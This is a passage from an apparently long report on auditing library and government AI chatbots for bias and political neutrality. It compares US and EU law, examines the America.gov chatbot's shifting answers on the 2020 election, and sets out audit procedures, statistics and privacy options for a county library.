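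The auditor must also protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, restrict and record access, and explain in writing why nothing else would work. The library must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. No other party may receive or access the data, which seems to rule out sending them to a judge model on another company's server. An open-weight judge running on the library's own computers would avoid this problem.

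Tests for viewpoint disparities usually need no personal data, so Article 4a becomes relevant only if the library wants to know whether patrons with different political opinions receive different service.

### One chatbot under both regimes

Suppose a library downloads an 8-billion-parameter model with an open-source licence, runs it on its own server and offers it as a chatbot under the library's name. An audit finds that patrons who write like English learners get fewer correct answers, and that the model writes better essays in favour of one party's housing policy than another's. The table compares the legal duties of three libraries that run this chatbot.

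| Finding or change | US county library with federal funds | US federal agency's library | City library in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer correct answers in a learner's English | No Title VI violation without intent; state law may differ | The Constitution forbids intentional discrimination | Possible indirect discrimination; the AI Act allows testing but does not require it |
| Better essays for one party | M-26-04 does not apply | Agency should check the model before use; a paid service needs contract terms | No AI Act duty to test unless the chatbot is meant to influence votes |
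| Patrons do not know it is a machine | No duty under the federal rules above | No duty under the federal rules above | Violation, unless it is obvious |
| Chatbot begins deciding benefit claims | Title VI still requires intent | "High-impact" if its output is a principal basis for the decision | Probably high-risk, with bias duties from December 2027 |

The first two rows show the main difference between US and EU law. The US has set an explicit standard of political neutrality for federal agencies but has withdrawn much of its federal enforcement against unintended racial disparities. The AI Act imposes no general duty of political neutrality, but other European law still covers unintended disparities. An EU directive from 2000 prohibits apparently neutral practices that put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without good justification, in areas that include education,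 social protection and services to the public. The library's gap concerns language, so a challenger would first have to show that it disadvantages an ethnic group, and the library could then try to justify it.

The two regimes could also treat a repair differently. A system prompt instruction to give every patron the same facts, whatever their name or English, would help the European library reduce the disparity. It should not cause problems for the federal one, since the executive order itself condemns discrimination by race or sex. An instruction to mention systemic racism in every answer about housing would be riskier for the federal library, because the order names that concept as part of DEI. Publishing the prompt beside the chat window would reduce that risk, since the ban on encoded judgements excludes those that the user can readily see.

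## How an institution can organise audits and act on them

The law rarely requires a fairness audit of a chatbot that only gives information, so most institutions must decide for themselves who tests the service, who may change it and what to tell the public. In autumn 2026, some of the answers given by a US government chatbot changed, and outsiders could not find out who or what had changed them.

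### The America.gov chatbot

America.gov, which launched on 29 September 2026, answers questions from about 29,000 government websites. Some of its first answers contradicted President Trump. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) quotes the chatbot's reply that official sources "do not show that widespread fraud changed the 2020 presidential election outcome". While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began declining to answer "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of a felony.

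The next day, users got conflicting answers. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports asking at about 9:15 a.m. who had won the 2020 election and getting a refusal. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but a colleague in Arkansas got the electoral vote count, 306 for Joe Biden and 232 for Trump. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers much like those of the first day. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot still contradicted a claim about record inflation under Biden while declining to discuss the election.

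*America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) cites the government's chief design officer as saying that the chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Gemini is a closed model, so America.gov is not an open-weight service, whichever version of Grok it uses. But a library with its own model can change answers in the same ways, by editing the system prompt, the filters or the documents.

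Nobody has established who made the change, or whether anyone did. The headline of Weissert's article attributes it to the White House, but The Straits Times said it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House told reporters only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several possible harmless explanations. The questions may be close to the limit of what a model treats as too political, so the reply varies by chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently, or the site may have reused stored answers, which it can do for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, also thought chance was a possible explanation, but said the guardrails might be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

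Stored answers alone can't explain refusals on both Tuesday and Wednesday morning, because a reply from Tuesday would have expired overnight. Chance alone is also a weak explanation. Lotz and the editor in New Jersey each asked about the election, the Capitol attack and Barack Obama's birthplace. If the service randomly declined each question half the time, it would refuse all six once in 64 attempts. However, the six refusals may not be independent, since one stored refusal can reach several users. A new instruction that someone later withdrew would fit the sequence, but so would two models that respond differently. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without the system prompt and a record of which model wrote each reply.

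A government website has good reasons to avoid commentary on candidates, and America.gov's published rules exclude "campaign or party information". But the winner of a past election is on the official record. Someone has to decide where commentary begins, and the public should be able to find out who decided and when. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration operates the site and that a White House team, the National Design Studio, built it. Counting Google and xAI, the work of four organisations could affect an answer. The General Services Administration did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the guardrails.

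A named owner and a dated public list of changes would have settled much of this within minutes. If the list showed a new instruction on 29 September, readers could debate whether it was justified; otherwise, they could look for a technical cause. Both measures will matter more from early 2027, when the government plans to let people complete forms and applications through the site, because a changed answer could then affect someone's Medicare enrolment.

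### Professional standards

As Wang and colleagues note in their library audit, the American Library Association's Code of Ethics begins with a commitment to equitable access and "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". Auditors can use this existing standard to test replies for accuracy and bias, and refusals count too because the standard covers "all requests". But the code doesn't specify how much difference between patrons is acceptable, and each library must decide who should check.

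The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) offers more specific help in its *AI Entry Point for Libraries and AI* (Cox and De Brasdefer, 2025). The document describes reference chatbots as a plausible use of AI and lists bias and unfair outcomes among the main risks. It also includes a self-assessment tool that libraries can use to evaluate those risks before adopting a system.

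The tool is a sensible start, but a library that assesses itself has a reason to give itself a pass, especially if it has already bought the hardware. An assessment made before adoption can also go out of date quickly, as some of America.gov's answers changed within hours of its launch. A library could reduce both problems by repeating the assessment after each major change and attaching test results to its answers. Readers can check a result such as "English learners got correct answers to 74% of 620 questions" much more easily than a statement such as "We have considered bias".

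### Interpreting results and using freed time

Wang and colleagues recommend that librarians and community members interpret audits together. Librarians can find factual errors and revise the system prompt, while patrons know better how a reply comes across to them. The team also suggests surveying patrons and watching people use a trial version. Watching can reveal problems that a test of replies misses, such as a patron giving up halfway through a 350-word answer about resetting a password.

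They also recommend repeating audits, since new versions of a model can introduce new biases. A library that runs its own copy can time most audits to its own decisions, but it also needs audits at regular intervals because its patrons change and its documents go out of date.

Wang and colleagues' last recommendation concerns the staff time that a chatbot frees, which librarians could spend on complex research, culturally sensitive questions, or help for job seekers and students who are the first in their family to attend university. They also raise the main objection, which is that a county can use the same efficiency argument to cut jobs or to reduce service at branches whose patrons most need to talk to a person. The job cuts may fall hardest on library workers from marginalised groups. Whether the chatbot makes the library fairer therefore depends on who decides how the freed time is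 used, and on whether the people affected have a say.

The objection is strong because a fairness audit of the chatbot would not detect this harm. Replies can be equally good for every group while patrons who can't use a chatbot lose the librarian who used to help them. Cuts can also remove the people who would check the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot takes over 150 emails a week that each took a librarian ten minutes, which frees 25 hours. If testing, reading replies and handling complaints takes 8 hours, 17 remain. If the county then cuts a half-time post of 20 hours, its librarians have three hours less each week for other work than before. The library should therefore hold a public meeting before launch to decide how to use the freed time, and later report how many hours went to each purpose.

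### An illustration: a county library with its own model

This example uses an invented county library and invented figures. The library has 12 branches and runs an open-weight model on its own server, and patrons have about 20,000 chats with the model a year.

| Task | Who does it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Own the service and approve changes | Head of reference, named beside the chat window | Records a reason for every change |
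| Test | Systems librarian and a county data analyst | Neither of them chose the model |
| Interpret | Three reference librarians and six paid patrons | They judge replies without knowing which group each went to |
| Switch the service off | Any librarian on duty | Only the owner can switch it back on |
| Hear appeals | Library board | Meets in public |

It should be easier to switch the service off than on. A librarian who sees the chatbot giving out a wrong voting deadline needs to stop it without waiting for a meeting, and an unnecessary stop inconveniences patrons for only a few hours. Restarting requires the owner's approval because someone has to confirm that the fault is gone.

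The owner also receives requests from people with power over the library. Suppose a county commissioner wants the chatbot to stop answering questions about a disputed sheriff's election. The request may be reasonable, for example if a recount is under way. The owner records the request, the decision and the reason in the same public list as any other change. This makes political pressure harder to apply in secret, though it cannot prevent it.

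**What triggers an audit.** The testers run a full audit after any change to the weights, the quantised copy, the system prompt or the search program. They also run one after three complaints about the same subject in a month, and otherwise every six months. Small edits to the documents, such as correcting a branch's opening hours, do not justify a full audit and get only the nightly check.

For that check, the server asks the model 20 factual questions on politically sensitive subjects, five times each, through the same route that patrons use. It alerts the owner if the model declines any one question at least twice. If the model normally declines 1% of such requests at random, the probability of a false alarm on a given night is

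20 × [1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴] ≈ 0.02,

or about one night in 50. If a new instruction makes the model decline one of the questions half the time, the check catches it on the first night with a probability of 81%, and by the second night with one of 96%. Silent omissions would escape this check, so the testers also compare one reply to each question with a list of essential facts every week.

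**A full audit.** In March the library replaces its model. The testers send 620 questions in two versions, one in standard English and one in a learner's English. That is enough to detect a gap of five percentage points if about a fifth of the questions get a correct answer in only one version. For 84 questions, only the standard version gets a correct answer, and for 40, only the learner's version does. The gap is

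(84 − 40) / 620 = 7.1 points,

with a 95% interval from about 3.6 to 10.6. Before the audit, the library had set five points as the gap that requires action.

The panel then reads all 124 pairs of replies without knowing which version each came from. Reading only the 84 would bias the result, since corrections could only shrink the gap. The panel decides that ten of the replies marked wrong among the 84, and four among the 40, were shorter but complete. The gap falls to (74 − 36) / 620, or 6.1 points, still above the limit. In most of the remaining 74 cases, the search program had missed the right page because of an unfamiliar phrase.

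The owner must now choose between stopping the service and repairing it while it runs. Stopping it treats everyone equally but takes help away from people who write at night, some of whom are the English learners the library wants to protect. The owner keeps it running, has the chatbot pass a question to a librarian whenever the search finds no close match, and sets a one-month deadline for the repair. Staff need another 620 questions to test the repair with the same precision. They should not reuse the old ones, because they may have adjusted the search program to suit them.

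The library publishes a page with the system prompt, the dated list of changes, the full test record and the panel's reasons. The page includes gaps below the limit so that readers can see whether one is growing. Publishing the prompt carries little risk for a service that explains forms and passwords, though some staff may worry that it helps people get around the prompt. The library can withhold details that would help someone attack the server.

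Patrons can complain through a link beneath each reply, by telephone or at any desk. The telephone and desk options matter for those who could not read the reply. Patrons don't have to give a name. A librarian answers the original question by the next working day, and the owner then finds out what went wrong. A patron who disagrees with the outcome can go to the library board.

A lack of complaints from a group is poor evidence that the chatbot serves it well, because a person who is wrongly told that she can't get a library card may believe the chatbot and so not complain.

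### Patron privacy and results by group

A library that keeps no record of its patrons' questions cannot leak them or hand them to the police, but it also can't find out whether its chatbot served immigrants worse than other patrons last year. The American Library Association's code gives librarians a professional duty to protect both users' confidentiality and their equal treatment. The federal government faces a related problem with America.gov. According to Stan, the order that set up the site forbids it to create "a centralized Federal system of records" on Americans.

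| Option | What the library can learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test with invented patrons only | Whether the service reacts to the cues that the auditor chose | No evidence about how real patrons fare |
| Keep counts but no text, such as refusals by language | Large gaps between broad groups | No check on whether answers were right |
| Offer an anonymous survey after the chat | Whether patrons felt helped, by traits they choose to state | Few respond, and they may be unusual |
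| Keep volunteers' chats for 30 days | Accuracy on real questions | The library must protect sensitive text |
| Guess traits from names or writing | Apparent results for everyone | Many guesses are wrong, and nobody consented |

Guessing users' demographics is the worst of these options. In an earlier test, Llama 3.1 8B recognised at most about one in nine Black users from their names, so results based on such guesses would describe the wrong people. Counts are safer, but small ones can identify a person. If a branch had only one chat in Tigrinya last month, publishing that it ended in a refusal would reveal what happened to the person who wrote it. The library could merge any row of fewer than ten chats into another row.

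A survey protects privacy better than stored chats but gives imprecise results. If 5% of the 20,000 chats lead to a response, the library gets 1,000 responses, perhaps 100 of them from English learners. If 80 of those 100 report that they got what they needed, the margin of error is about eight points, too wide to reveal a five-point gap. Patrons who don't notice that an answer was wrong will also report that it helped.

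Some people will not state their ethnicity or immigration history even in an anonymous survey. Randomised response, a method from the 1960s, protects them by adding chance to each answer. For a yes-or-no question, the patron's own device sends the true answer half the time and the result of a coin toss the other half. A quarter of the recorded answers are then false, and nobody can tell which. If two groups are equal in size, and shares a and b of them felt helped, the recorded gap is

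(0.75a + 0.25b) − (0.25a + 0.75b) = 0.5(a − b).

The gap appears half as large, so the survey needs four times as many responses to detect it. For a group that makes up a tenth of patrons, it needs about nine times as many. One county library would rarely get that many responses, but several might if they pooled their surveys.

A library with its own server can also use it to run a judge model that scores each chat soon after it ends, adds the result to the counts and deletes the text. But nobody can recheck those scores later, so the library would need chats from some volunteers to check the judge.

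The county library could reasonably rely on invented patrons for its regular audits, publish broad counts and run a survey each year. It would ask for volunteers only if the results conflicted, for example if the tests showed no gap but English learners reported getting much worse help. This arrangement will miss moderate gaps that affect small groups. A library that finds that unacceptable has to keep more information about its patrons, and should ask the groups concerned whether they want it to do so.

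### In-house, shared and independent auditing

A library's own staff can test the complete service on the day it changes, and they know what patrons ask. But they also have the most reason to find nothing wrong, particularly if the director has praised the chatbot in public. The work is also considerable for one institution, since 620 questions take about 207 hours to write if each question and its list of facts takes 20 minutes.

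Libraries can share that work. Suppose that ten of them use the same questions for 70% of the test, on subjects such as passwords and federal forms, and each writes the other 30% about its own county. Each library then spends about

(0.7 × 207) / 10 + 0.3 × 207 ≈ 77 hours.

With a shared set, libraries can also compare results and see whether a fault comes from the model they all use or from one library's documents. But if the shared questions overlook a group, that group goes untested in all ten counties. Libraries therefore need to keep their local questions too, since a test of common subjects reveals little about a library's own pages.

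An independent auditor has less reason to protect the service but may not be able to examine how it works. The reporters who questioned America.gov saw its answers change within hours but could not find the cause. Wang and colleagues had the weights of three models but no access to a library's working chatbot. A public service should therefore give outside auditors access to its system prompt, documents and list of changes, along with a copy of the exact weights, which is easy to provide when the model is open-weight.

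Payment can also weaken independence, because an auditor who hopes for another contract may soften the findings. The library board, rather than the head of reference, should hire the auditor, for a fixed fee and with a guaranteed right to publish. A university may do the work cheaply in exchange for data, but researchers have their own interests, such as a preference for striking results.

The cheapest sound arrangement for the county library is probably to combine audits by its own staff with a yearly outside check. Staff run the nightly checks and the audits after each change, using a shared set of questions. Once a year, an outside auditor picks 60 replies at random from the library's record and scores them without seeing the original scores. If the staff mis-scored 5% of all replies, the chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The auditor also adds questions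 that the library has not seen, in case staff have tuned the chatbot to the familiar ones. If the two sets of scores disagree, the library publishes both.
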